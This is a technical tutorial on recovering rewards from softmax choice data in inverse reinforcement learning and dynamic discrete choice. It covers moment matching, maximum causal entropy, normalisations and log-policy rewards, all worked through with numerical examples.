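# Recovering rewards from softmax policies by moment matching

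## What does it mean to recover a reward from softmax choices?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward, meaning a numerical score for each available action, from a record of someone's choices. For example, suppose an expert faces the same situation repeatedly and takes action A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. The goal is to find the reward that produced these frequencies. Economists study the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice, and the classic example is John Rust's 1987 model of when to replace a bus engine. One method, moment matching, fits a reward whose predicted choices reproduce selected averages of the observed choices.

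Someone who always took the highest-scoring action would never produce a 50/30/20 split, unless actions tied exactly. In the standard theory of decisions over time, the best policy generally picks a single action in each situation, but different people in the same observed situation typically choose differently, as Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The usual fix is the softmax rule, which makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value.

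For a single choice with no consequences, rewards of 0.92 for A, 0.41 for B and 0 for C have exponentials of about 2.5, 1.5 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 5, gives choice frequencies of 50%, 30% and 20%. Rewards of 10.92, 10.41 and 10 give the same frequencies, because adding a constant to every reward multiplies every exponential by the same factor, so the frequencies determine only the differences between rewards.

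### States, values and the softmax policy

Most choices affect what happens later, so the model includes a state s, which is everything about the current situation that bears on the choice and on what follows. In each state the expert picks an action a from a finite list and receives a reward r(s,a) that the analyst cannot see. The next state is s' with probability p(s'|s,a), and the expert then chooses again. A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least zero and below one. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and the expert policy is the one the analyst observes. The expectation E of a quantity is its average weighted by probability. The value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from following it.

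With many steps, the softmax rule applies to long-run value, since an action can be worth taking for where it leads:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/τ)

Here Q is the soft Q, the long-run value of taking action a in state s. The temperature τ sets how sharply choice responds to value. Near zero, the expert almost always takes the best action; at very high temperatures, all actions become about equally likely. Choices alone cannot separate τ from the scale of the reward, because doubling both leaves every probability where it was. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, therefore set τ to 1 by convention. At that temperature two equations define the values:

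Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')]

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a)

The top line is the soft Bellman equation. V is the soft value of a state, a smoothed version of the largest Q available there. It exceeds that largest Q by at most the logarithm of the number of actions, which is about 1.10 for three actions. Q and V depend on each other, and the two equations have exactly one solution for a given bounded reward. Kang (2026) gives the standard argument for this in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. It starts from any guess for Q and applies the two equations repeatedly, and each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

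Taking logarithms of the softmax rule gives log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). The log of the ratio between two action probabilities is therefore the difference between their soft Qs, which we can estimate directly from the action frequencies. Recovering the reward also requires subtracting the expected future value included in each soft Q.

Suppose that B and C end the process with no further reward, while A leads to a second state whose soft value is 1. Let γ be 0.9 and let C's reward be 0. The 50/30/20 split again gives a Q of 0.92 for A and 0.41 for B. But 0.90 of A's 0.92 comes from the second state, so A's immediate reward is only about 0.02, while B's is 0.41. The expert chooses A most often even though B has the higher reward, so an analyst who ranked rewards by choice frequency would get the order wrong.

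### Why an entropy bonus and hidden shocks give the same rule

The exponential form needs some justification, and the two fields give different ones.

In machine learning, the expert likes to keep options in play. Entropy, −Σ π log π, measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability: it is 0 when one action is certain and 1.10 when three are equally likely. Suppose that the expert maximises reward plus entropy at every step. In a given state the task is then to choose probabilities q_a that make

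Σ_a q_a Q(s,a) − Σ_a q_a log q_a

as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities held to a sum of one, gives Q(s,a) − log q_a − 1 = η, where η is the same number for every action. So q_a is proportional to exp Q(s,a), which is the softmax rule. Substituting it back gives a maximum of log Σ exp Q(s,a), which is the soft value.

The one-step example shows the trade-off between reward and entropy. With rewards of 0.92, 0.41 and 0, the 50/30/20 mix has an average reward of 0.58 and an entropy of 1.03, for a total of 1.61. Always taking A has a total of 0.92, all of it from reward. Choosing evenly has an average reward of 0.44 and an entropy of 1.10, for a total of 1.54.

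In the economists' account, the expert sees a private shock to the utility of each action before choosing, adds it to Q(s,a), and takes the action with the largest total. The expert never randomises, but the choices look random to the analyst, who does not see the shocks. In Rust's model, which extended Daniel McFadden's earlier work on one-off choices, the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a long right tail. The probability that a Gumbel shock falls below x is exp(−exp(−(x−δ))), where δ sets the location.

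This distribution makes the algebra work because the largest of several independent Gumbel variables is itself Gumbel. The probability that every total Q(s,a) + ε(a) falls below x is the product of the separate probabilities, and multiplying them adds their exponents:

exp(−exp(−(x−δ)) · Σ_a exp Q(s,a))

That is the same curve shifted right by log Σ exp Q(s,a). If the shocks average zero, the expected value of the largest total is therefore V(s). One more integral shows that the probability of a particular action having the largest total is again given by the softmax formula.

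Both accounts lead to the same softmax rule and the same soft Bellman equation. Since that equation has only one solution, the same reward and discount factor give the same soft Q and the same policy. Kang proves this for an entropy bonus of weight one and mean-zero shocks of unit scale, following derivations in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025). Shocks with a nonzero mean would shift every Q value by the same constant without changing the choice probabilities.

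The two models also have a more intuitive link. As Rawat and Rust explain, the entropy bonus in one is the expected value of the hidden part of the reward, the shock, in the other. An expert who takes C only 20% of the time must have drawn an unusually good shock for C whenever they choose it. The average shock for a chosen action is −log π(a|s), which is 0.69 for A, 1.20 for B and 1.61 for C. Weighted by how often the expert takes each action, these average 1.03, the entropy of the policy.

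Researchers in the two fields were slow to connect their work. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) called the overlap intriguing and asked for more exchange between the fields. In *A Relation Analysis of Markov Decision Process Frameworks*, Mai and Jaillet (2020) credit Stefano Ermon and colleagues with recognising the equivalence in 2015 for problems with a fixed end date, and extend it to problems without one. The fields still use different terms, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) helps translate between them.

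| Symbol | Inverse reinforcement learning | Dynamic discrete choice |
|---|---|---|
| Q(s,a) | soft Q | choice-specific value |
| V(s) | soft value | inclusive value, or Emax |
| π(a\|s) | softmax policy | conditional choice probability (multinomial logit) |
| τ | temperature, or weight on entropy | scale of the utility shocks |

The two models differ on whether taking C was a mistake. In the shock model it was not, because C was the best action on that occasion. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prefer to treat the entropy bonus as a way to model an imperfect expert's lapses, and on that reading each choice of C in the one-step example loses 0.92 of reward. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own behaviour at all. No record of states and actions can settle the matter, since both models predict the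 same record. The choice of model doesn't affect the estimate of r, but it does affect how well off we judge the expert to be.

The equivalence also depends on the shocks following a Gumbel distribution. Mai and Jaillet prove that models with general shocks, including correlated ones, form a strictly wider class than the entropy model. When the shocks are normally distributed, the choice probabilities have no closed-form expression.

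### Three goals that a good fit may or may not serve

Analysts judge a candidate reward by how well its softmax policy fits the record, and moment matching is one of two common ways to measure that fit. A moment is the expectation of a function of the data. For example, the function that equals 1 when the expert takes A and 0 otherwise has a moment of 0.5 in the record, so moment matching requires the fitted policy to give 0.5 as well. A function used this way is called a test function, and a test function that the analyst picks in advance is called a feature.

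The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to the observed choices. For 100 choices split 50/30/20, a policy with those same proportions scores −103.0 and a policy of equal thirds scores −109.9, so the first fits the choices better. Over many steps, the full log-likelihood also includes terms for the next-state probabilities. These do not depend on the reward, so *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (2022) drops them when maximising over rewards. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the two criteria give the same fit.

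A perfect score can look like success at three different things, and they make very different demands.

Imitating the expert is the least demanding goal because it takes only the expert policy, and in the three-action example a table of frequencies is enough. A reward can still help when there are too many states to tabulate, because it may describe behaviour more compactly than a list of action probabilities. Rawat and Rust cite a Google Maps project that fitted a route-preference model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16–24%. The model only had to produce good routes, so its parameters did not need to be the only ones that fit.

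Comparing policies requires more. Someone may want to know how much better always taking A is than always taking C, measured by the expert's own reward. van der Laan and colleagues show that the log-policy reward, r(s,a) = log π(a|s), is enough for this. In the one-step example, it is −0.69 for A and −1.61 for C, a gap of 0.92, which is the same as under the rewards of 0.92 and 0. The log-policy reward generally gets each policy's value wrong, but by the same amount for every policy, so the differences between policies are correct. The result holds for the next-state probabilities under which the expert acted and for the expert's own discount factor. With a different discount factor, the comparison will usually require the reward itself.

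Economists most often want to learn the reward itself, because they ask about conditions that nobody has yet observed. For example, Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied little, so past behaviour offers almost no guide to the effect of a cut. In work that Rawat and Rust describe, Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated drivers' preferences under the existing tax and then computed what would happen under others. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Unlike imitation, this kind of forecast relies on the estimated preferences themselves. Many rewards fit the same choices equally well, so picking one requires an assumption from outside the choice data.

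### Two meanings of "normalisation"

Such an assumption is usually called a normalisation, which is confusing because the same word also describes making probabilities sum to one. Van der Laan and colleagues use it in both senses within a few pages, so the two operations need separate names.

The probability constraint requires exp r(s,a) to sum to one over the actions in every state. The exponentiated rewards are then probabilities, and the reward that fits the expert is the log-policy reward, which is −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61 in the example. Imposing the constraint requires no assumptions about the expert's preferences.

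A reward normalisation is a rule that selects one reward among those that fit equally well. If the analyst means the selected reward to be the true one, the rule is also a claim about the agent's tastes. Commonly, the analyst chooses an anchor action and fixes its reward in advance in every state, for example by setting the reward for C to zero. Another normalisation makes the rewards in each state average zero.

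In the one-step example, it hardly matters which of these the analyst uses, because the probability constraint and the anchor give scores that differ by 1.61 for every action, so the gaps and the ranking are the same. In the version where A leads to a second state, both rewards still reproduce the expert's choices exactly, but they rank the actions differently. Anchoring on C, whose true reward is zero in that version, gives 0.02 for A and 0.41 for B. The probability constraint forces the soft value of every state to zero, so the reward for A has to include the second state's value, and A ranks above B, at −0.69 against −1.20.

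## Why does matching expected features give a softmax reward model?

The moments to match usually come from an assumption about the reward. The analyst picks features f(s,a) and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, r(s,a) = θ·f(s,a), with unknown weights θ. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the example of highway driving, where one feature might record a collision and another whether the car is in the middle lane. They could drive competently but did not believe they could write down the right weights.

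With a reward of this form, the value of a policy π is

E_π[Σ_t γ^t r(s_t,a_t)] = θ·μ(π), where μ(π) = E_π[Σ_t γ^t f(s_t,a_t)]

Here s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, and μ(π) lists the policy's discounted feature totals. Two policies with the same totals earn the same expected reward, whatever the weights are. So a policy that matches the expert's totals does as well as the expert under the expert's own reward, and an analyst can find one without learning that reward. If two policies' totals are within a distance ε of each other and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, the policies' expected rewards differ by at most ε.

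Abbeel and Ng wanted only the policy, and they say that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the expert's reward. The algorithm repeatedly finds the reward weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to a collection. It then mixes the collected policies, drawing one at random at the start of each run, so that the mixture's feature totals come close to the expert's.

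For example, suppose that actions A, B and C are routes to work that save 2, 1 and 0 minutes, that minutes saved is the only feature, and that the choice has no later consequences. An expert who takes them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time saves 1.3 minutes on average. So does someone who takes A 65% of the time and C the rest, or A 30% of the time and B the rest. Any policy that takes A, B and C with probabilities 0.3 + c, 0.7 − 2c and c matches the expert's average, as long as c is from 0 to 0.35.

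Requiring the policy to be optimal for some reward does not remove the ambiguity. The best policy always takes A and saves 2 minutes if the weight on minutes saved is positive, and always takes C and saves none if the weight is negative. Only a weight of zero is compatible with an average of 1.3, and then every policy is optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that many rewards can make one policy optimal and many policies can share the same feature totals.

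### Choosing the least committed policy

Their solution was to pick the matching policy with the most entropy. The principle goes back to the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who proposed in 1957 that someone who knows only a few averages should adopt the most spread-out distribution consistent with them. Anything more concentrated would express a preference that the averages do not support. All of these policies save 1.3 minutes on average:

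| Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.611 |
| 0.650 | 0 | 0.350 | 0.647 |
| 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.898 |
| 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1.0297 |
| 0.495 | 0.310 | 0.195 | 1.0299 |

The bottom row has the most entropy of any policy with this average. We can derive it by maximising the entropy over the action probabilities q_a while holding the average feature, Σ_a q_a f_a, at 1.3. A Lagrange multiplier θ, which weights the constraint against the entropy, turns this into maximising entropy plus θ Σ_a q_a f_a. This is the earlier problem of maximising reward plus entropy, with θf_a as the reward and the multiplier θ as the reward weight, so q_a is proportional to exp(θf_a).

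The average determines the weight θ. Writing x for exp θ, the three exponentials are x², x and 1, and the average is (2x² + x)/(x² + x + 1). Setting this to 1.3 gives 0.7x² − 0.3x − 1.3 = 0, whose positive root is x = 1.594, so θ = ln 1.594 = 0.466. The fitted rewards are 0.93, 0.47 and 0, close to the 0.92, 0.41 and 0 that reproduce the 50/30/20 split exactly.

A forecasting argument also supports the maximum-entropy policy. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the expert saves 1.3 minutes on average and must give each route a probability. The forecaster's loss is −log of the probability given to the route the expert takes. The maximum-entropy forecast has an average loss of 1.03 per choice against every expert with that average saving. Any other forecast does worse against at least one of these experts. For example, forecasting 50/30/20 has an average loss of 1.05 against the expert who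 takes A 30% of the time and B 70%. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) proves the general version for sequences of decisions. The maximum-entropy policy has the smallest worst-case average loss among all forecasts that use only what the expert could have seen by each step.

Neither argument assumes that the expert enjoys variety or receives private shocks. The softmax form comes from what the analyst chose to match and from assuming nothing more about the expert's behavior. The method would fit a softmax model and a reward even to an expert who behaves entirely differently, so getting a softmax model is not evidence that the expert follows one.

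### The derivation over many steps

Over time, the problem is to choose the policy that maximises

H(π) = E_π[−Σ_t γ^t log π(a_t|s_t)]

subject to μ(π) = μ_E, where μ_E lists the expert's feature totals. The action probabilities in each state must also sum to one. H(π) adds up the entropy of each choice given the state in which the expert makes it, with later choices discounted like later rewards. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey call this causal entropy. With a list of multipliers θ, one for each feature, the Lagrangian is

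L(π,θ) = H(π) + θ·(μ(π) − μ_E)

Writing out H and μ and collecting terms gives

L(π,θ) = E_π[Σ_t γ^t (θ·f(s_t,a_t) − log π(a_t|s_t))] − θ·μ_E

The last term does not depend on the policy. The rest is the expected discounted sum of reward plus entropy, with reward θ·f(s,a). We already know that the maximiser is the softmax policy whose soft Q solves the soft Bellman equation for this reward, so the multipliers become reward weights here too.

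Gleave and Toyer derive the same policy for a fixed-horizon problem by differentiating directly. But they think the resemblance to ordinary planning only somewhat justifies interpreting θ as the weights of a reward.

It remains to find θ. For any fixed weights, the largest value of the Lagrangian over policies is

g(θ) = E[V_θ(s_0)] − θ·μ_E

where V_θ is the soft value under the reward θ·f and s_0 is the starting state. A policy that matches the features makes the penalty term zero, so g(θ) is at least as large as the entropy of every matching policy. The dual problem is to lower this ceiling as far as possible. In the route example, g is log 3 = 1.099 at a weight of zero and falls to its minimum of 1.030 at 0.466, where it equals the largest entropy in the table.

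Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey give two conditions for the upper bound to equal the maximum entropy: some policy must match the features, and the solution must give every action positive probability. An expert who always takes A fails the second condition, since no finite weight produces an average of exactly 2.

Whether the problem is convex depends on the choice of variables, which is why Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey treat it as convex while Gleave and Toyer say that it generally is not. Convexity guarantees that there are no false optima. The chance of reaching a later state is a product of earlier action probabilities, so the feature totals are not linear in the separate π(a|s). They are linear in the occupation measure, which is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes each action in each state, and the entropy is concave in it. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning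 for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) uses the occupation measure to derive a convex dual in a harder setting, where each agent responds to the average behaviour of a very large population and the features to match are long-run averages.

### The dual is maximum likelihood

Minimising g also fits the softmax model by maximum likelihood. Give the expert's choice at step t a weight of γ^t in the log-likelihood. Substituting Q_θ(s,a) − V_θ(s) for log π_θ(a|s), and then using the soft Bellman equation, turns the sum into

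E_expert[Σ_t γ^t (θ·f(s_t,a_t) + γV_θ(s_{t+1}) − V_θ(s_t))]

Each next-state value cancels the current-state value one step later, which leaves only the first:

θ·μ_E − E[V_θ(s_0)] = −g(θ)

So the weights that minimise the dual also maximise this likelihood. The cancellation replaces an expected next value with the value that actually followed. This replacement is exact with unlimited data but, as Gleave and Toyer warn, only approximate with a finite record, where next states may not occur in their true proportions.

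The discounted likelihood also differs from the one economists usually use, which counts every observed choice equally. Both peak at the true weights when the expert follows the softmax model, but they can peak at different weights when no weights fit exactly.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, prove the duality for discounted problems that never end. They also show that the likelihood is concave when the reward is linear in the features, so any point where its gradient is zero is a best fit. Their likelihood is still well defined when the reward is nonlinear, such as a neural network, but the maximum-entropy derivation no longer applies and a point with zero gradient may not be a best fit.

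The gradient of the likelihood is simple. A small change in the weights changes V_θ(s_0) by the features that the softmax policy expects to collect from there on, so

∇_θ log-likelihood = μ_E − μ(π_θ)

This is the expert's feature totals minus the model's. If the expert saves more minutes than the model, the weight on minutes saved should rise. At the optimum the difference is zero, which is the matching constraint again. The algorithm follows directly:

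1. Average the discounted feature totals over the expert's recorded runs to get μ_E, and start with any weights, such as zero.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equation for the reward θ·f, and form the softmax policy π_θ.
3. Run π_θ forward through the next-state probabilities to find how often it visits each state, and compute μ(π_θ).
4. Add a small multiple of μ_E − μ(π_θ) to θ.
5. Go back to step 2 until the difference is negligible.

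In the route example, a weight of zero makes all three routes equally likely, so the average time saved is 1 minute, which is 0.3 minutes too little. With a step size of 1, the weight goes from 0 to 0.30, then to 0.40 and 0.44, and settles at 0.466.

Steps 2 and 3 take a lot of computation because each change in the weights requires solving a whole planning problem again. Zeng and colleagues avoid this by improving the policy only once between reward updates, and they prove that their method still converges.

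Ziebart, Maas and colleagues tested the original algorithm on more than 100,000 miles of location data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described the network's more than 300,000 road segments and the turns between them with 22 features covering road type, speed, number of lanes and type of turn. On trips held back from fitting, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for always predicting the fastest route.

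### What the features leave out

Suppose a second expert takes the same three routes 60%, 10% and 30% of the time. This expert also saves 1.3 minutes on average, so the algorithm gives them the same weight (0.466), rewards and predicted frequencies (0.495, 0.310 and 0.195). The fitted reward ranks B above C, even though this expert takes C three times as often as B. The gradient is zero, and more data from the same expert would not change the answer.

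The poor fit to the second expert shows up in the likelihood, but not in a check that the moments match. The fitted policy's average log-likelihood is −1.03 per choice for either expert, because its log-probabilities are linear in minutes saved and both experts save the same number of minutes on average. That is almost exactly the best any policy could achieve for the first expert, but a policy with the second expert's choice frequencies would achieve −0.90.

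Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also depends on the features. If the second expert cares only about minutes saved, the fitted policy gets exactly the same average reward as they do. But suppose their true rewards are 0.69, −1.10 and 0, which reproduce their choices exactly. The expert then averages 0.31, while the fitted policy averages about zero because it takes B far too often. Abbeel and Ng show that the loss stays small if the part of the reward the features miss is small, but here that part is large.

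Adding a feature that equals 1 for B and 0 otherwise solves this. The algorithm must then match the frequency of B as well as the average minutes saved, and in this example those two numbers determine all three frequencies. If there are enough features to separate every action in every state, the fitted policy must reproduce all of the expert's frequencies. *IRL Identification Boundaries*, part of the documentation for the estimation software econirl, therefore states that feature matching recovers the reward only if the supplied features can express it, and only under a normalisation.

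### Why chance outcomes require causal entropy

The 2008 method maximised the entropy of whole trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. When each action has only one possible result, this gives the same policy as maximising causal entropy. For example, a driver reaches a fork where one road leads straight to the destination and the other splits in two further on. All three routes carry the same reward, and there is no discounting. Maximising entropy over trajectories gives each route a probability of one third. The softmax policy gives the same probabilities. The road that splits has an extra soft value of log 2 because it offers a later choice, so the driver takes it two thirds of the time, split equally between its two routes.

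Ziebart and colleagues contrasted this with a softmax over ordinary best-case values, which adds no value for the second choice and gives the direct route a probability of one half. That model predicted the taxi routes slightly less well, matching 77.3% of the distance.

Chance breaks the agreement. Suppose that a safe action pays 0 and a risky one pays 4 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise. The risky action loses 0.5 on average, so its soft Q is −0.5 and the causal model gives it a probability of

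exp(−0.5) / (1 + exp(−0.5)) = 0.38

The 2008 method weights each trajectory by its exponentiated reward times the probability of its chance outcomes. The total weight is 0.1·exp(4) + 0.9·exp(−1) = 5.79 for the risky action and 1 for the safe one. The risky action therefore gets a probability of 5.79/6.79 = 0.85, even though it has the lower expected reward.

Nearly all of that 5.79 comes from the rare payoff of 4. In the trajectory model, the risky action gives this payoff 94% of the time, instead of the true 10%. No policy could produce those trajectories, because the expert chooses the action and not the result. Gleave and Toyer explain that the model lets the agent get a lucky outcome in exchange for a penalty equal to the log of its probability. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) describes the same fault as an unrealistic degree of control over the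 environment, and warns that it leads to extremely risky behaviour. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) states formally that the best distribution over trajectories may not factor into a policy multiplied by the known next-state probabilities.

The 2008 paper explicitly presents its method as an approximation. Its exact formula fixes all the chance outcomes in advance, applies the trajectory model to each case and averages the results. In this example, the expert takes the risky action with probability 0.98 when it will succeed and 0.27 when it will fail, for an average of 0.34. This is a strange model, since it describes an expert who can see the result before choosing. The exact formula also usually takes too much computation, so the method assumes that chance has little effect on behaviour and that the sum of exponentiated rewards is the same in every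 case. In this example, however, the sum is 55.6 when the risky action will succeed and 1.4 when it will fail.

Even with the true odds restored, maximising the entropy of whole trajectories still favours actions with unpredictable results. Gleave and Toyer show that trajectory entropy is causal entropy plus the entropy of the environment's transitions. The risky action's outcome has an entropy of 0.33. Adding that to its expected reward of −0.5 raises its probability from 0.38 to 0.46, although the expert has the same choices as before. Causal entropy excludes this bonus because it counts only the randomness in the expert's own choices, given what the expert knows when making them.

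The error carries over to the recovered reward. Suppose the payoff is the only feature, and an expert who follows the causal model chooses the risky action 38% of the time. In the trajectory model, no weight on the payoff, positive or negative, brings the probability of the risky action below 49%, so that model cannot match this expert. The causal model matches the expert with a weight of exactly 1.

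### Whose states the average runs over

The model's feature totals come from trajectories that the model generates. If its policy chooses different actions from the expert early on, it visits different states and collects different features. An analyst could instead compare the expert's action with the actions the model would take in each state the expert visited. The two methods can give different rewards.

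Suppose that an expert outside a shop decides whether to go in and, once inside, whether to buy something. The only feature is a purchase, and γ is 0.9. The expert goes in 80% of the time and then buys half the time, for a discounted total of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36 purchases. Matching that total along the model's own trajectories requires a weight of 0.33, at which the model goes in 69% of the time and then buys 58% of the time. Matching purchases at the states the expert visited instead requires a weight of zero, because a purchase is only possible inside the shop and the expert buys half the time there. At that weight the model goes in only 65% of the time, and its discounted total is 0.29 rather than 0.36.

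The two tests conflict because no single weight produces both the 80% and the 50%. If the expert followed a softmax policy for this feature, the true weight would satisfy both tests.

The comparison at the expert's states can still reproduce the likelihood gradient if it uses a different function. Let F(s,a) be the discounted feature total that the model expects from taking action a in state s and following π_θ afterwards. Then

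μ_E − μ(π_θ) = E_expert[Σ_t γ^t (F(s_t,a_t) − Σ_b π_θ(b|s_t) F(s_t,b))]

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) proves this identity, which we can illustrate with the shop. F is 0.9 times the model's chance of buying for going in, and zero for staying out. At a weight of 0.33, the model goes in too rarely, which contributes +0.059, and buys too often once inside, which contributes −0.059, so the two errors cancel. On the right-hand side, the states come from the expert's record, but F still depends on where the model would go next.

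Sanghvi and colleagues use this form of the gradient to connect the machine-learning method with three estimators from economics. All four maximise the likelihood of the expert's actions under a softmax policy, but differ in how they calculate the future part of Q. Rust's nested fixed-point algorithm solves the soft Bellman equation again for every candidate reward. If the reward is linear in the features and both methods use the same discounting, it is the same estimator as maximum causal entropy.

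The conditional choice probability method, which Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller introduced in 1993, avoids solving the equation. It estimates the expert's action frequencies from the record and calculates future values as though the expert will keep to them. In the shop, it uses the observed 50% chance of buying to calculate the value of going in, and the fitted weight is 0.30 instead of 0.33. Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira's nested pseudo-likelihood algorithm starts the same way, then replaces the observed frequencies with the fitted policy and repeats. It converges to Rust's answer if the first estimate is close enough to the truth.

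The shortcut makes training much faster. On a simulated car-on-a-hill task with 10,000 states, Sanghvi and colleagues report training times of 4,196 seconds for maximum causal entropy, 589 for nested pseudo-likelihood and 194 for the conditional choice probability method. On their largest grid world, the conditional choice probability method was 103 times as fast as maximum causal entropy.

Both shortcuts need more data than maximum causal entropy. In a grid with only three features, marking paths, obstacles and the goal, maximum causal entropy did well with few recorded runs while both shortcuts did badly. A handful of runs is enough to learn that the expert avoids obstacles, but not enough to estimate how often it takes each action in every square. The advantage disappeared on the car task, where each state had its own feature and feature totals were as hard to estimate as the policy. All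 the methods did badly there until they had about 400 runs, at which point they performed about equally well.

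## What happens when exponentiated rewards must sum to one?

Every estimator so far has to work out where the expert's actions lead, so each one needs the next-state probabilities and the discount factor. The first version of the 2026 paper by van der Laan and colleagues contains an estimator that uses neither. It chooses the reward r that maximises

E[r(S,A)] subject to Σ_a exp r(s,a) = 1 in every state s

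Here S is a state in the expert's record and A is the action the expert took there, so the objective is the average reward of the observed actions.

Without the constraint, the problem has no solution, because adding a constant to every reward raises the average by that constant, which can be arbitrarily large. Under the constraint, one action's reward can rise only if another's falls. The exponentiated rewards form a policy, and r(s,a) is the log-probability of action a in state s under that policy. The average reward is therefore the average log-likelihood of the expert's recorded actions, and maximizing it gives the policy under which those actions are most probable.

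### The solution

Take the expert who chooses A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time in a single state. With a multiplier λ for the constraint, the Lagrangian is

0.5 r_A + 0.3 r_B + 0.2 r_C − λ(exp r_A + exp r_B + exp r_C − 1)

Setting the derivative for each reward to zero gives 0.5 = λ exp r_A, 0.3 = λ exp r_B and 0.2 = λ exp r_C. The left-hand sides add up to 1 and the right-hand sides to λ, so λ is 1. Each exponentiated reward therefore equals the frequency of its choice, and the rewards are the logarithms of those frequencies: −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61. The average reward over the expert's choices is −1.03, which is minus the entropy of the policy.

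The permitted reward with the highest average under π is r = log π. The average for any other permitted r is lower by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_a π(a) log(π(a)/exp r_a), which is zero when exp r equals π and positive otherwise. Setting every reward to −1.10, for example, gives an average 0.07 below the maximum. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same decomposition to show that maximum likelihood over all policies returns the expert policy when the data are unlimited.

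With many states there is one constraint per state, and so one multiplier λ(s) per state. Let ρ(s) be the share of the record that the expert spends in state s, or the density of s if states are continuous. The Lagrangian becomes

Σ_s ρ(s) Σ_a π(a|s) r(s,a) − Σ_s λ(s) [Σ_a exp r(s,a) − 1]

Now change the reward by a small multiple of some test function h(s,a). At the maximum the first-order effect must be zero, which requires

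Σ_s ρ(s) Σ_a π(a|s) h(s,a) = Σ_s λ(s) Σ_a exp r(s,a) h(s,a)

To find the multiplier for a particular state, let h equal 1 for every action in that state and 0 everywhere else. The left-hand side is then ρ(s), because the expert's action probabilities sum to one. The right-hand side is λ(s), because the exponentiated rewards do too. So λ(s) = ρ(s), and the first-order condition is

E[h(S,A)] = E[Σ_a exp r(S,a) h(S,a)]

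for every test function h. This is moment matching with exp r(s,a) as the fitted policy. Both sides average over the states that the expert visited, so the analyst never has to simulate where the fitted policy would go.

If the reward can be any function of state and action, so can h. Setting h to 1 for one action in one state, and to 0 otherwise, gives exp r(s,a) = π(a|s) in every state the expert visits, so the solution is the log-policy reward, r(s,a) = log π(a|s). This reward is finite only if the expert takes every action with positive probability, which van der Laan and colleagues assume.

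The multiplier measures how fast the objective would rise if the constraint were relaxed. If the exponentiated rewards in one state could sum to 1.01 instead of 1, every reward there could rise by about 0.01. If that state accounts for 30% of the record, the overall average would rise by about 0.003, or 0.3 times the relaxation.

The rewards that satisfy the constraint do not form a convex set. With two actions, the rewards (log 0.8, log 0.2) and (log 0.2, log 0.8) both satisfy it, but at their midpoint both rewards are log 0.4 and the exponentials sum to only 0.8. Allowing the sum to be at most one makes the set convex without changing the answer, because if the sum in some state were below one, raising every reward in that state would improve the solution.

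### Why the discount factor disappears

The constraint makes the soft value zero in every state. If V is zero everywhere, the soft Bellman equation gives Q(s,a) = r(s,a), and the soft value is log Σ_a exp r(s,a) = log 1 = 0. V = 0 therefore satisfies the equation, and it is the only solution.

Combining log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) with the soft Bellman equation gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s')]

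*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a version of this formula for policies that change over time. The discount factor and the next-state probabilities appear only in the last term, where they multiply soft values. If the soft values are all zero, neither affects the reward.

The shop example, where the expert goes in 80% of the time and then buys half the time, shows what this leaves out. Suppose staying out, buying and leaving without buying all have a true reward of zero, so only the reward for going in is unknown. Being inside has a soft value of log 2, or 0.69, because the expert has two zero-reward options there. How much of that value counts towards going in depends on the discount factor and on whether the door is open, since the process ends with no further reward if the door is locked.

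| Discount factor | Chance the door is open | True reward for going in | Log-policy reward for going in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1.39 | −0.22 |
| 0.9 | 100% | 0.76 | −0.22 |
| 0.9 | 50% | 1.07 | −0.22 |

These three experts have different tastes or circumstances but choose with the same frequencies. The constrained estimator uses only those frequencies, so the log-policy reward for staying out is −1.61 in every row, and the estimated gap between going in and staying out is always 1.39. That is the true gap only for the expert with a discount factor of zero.

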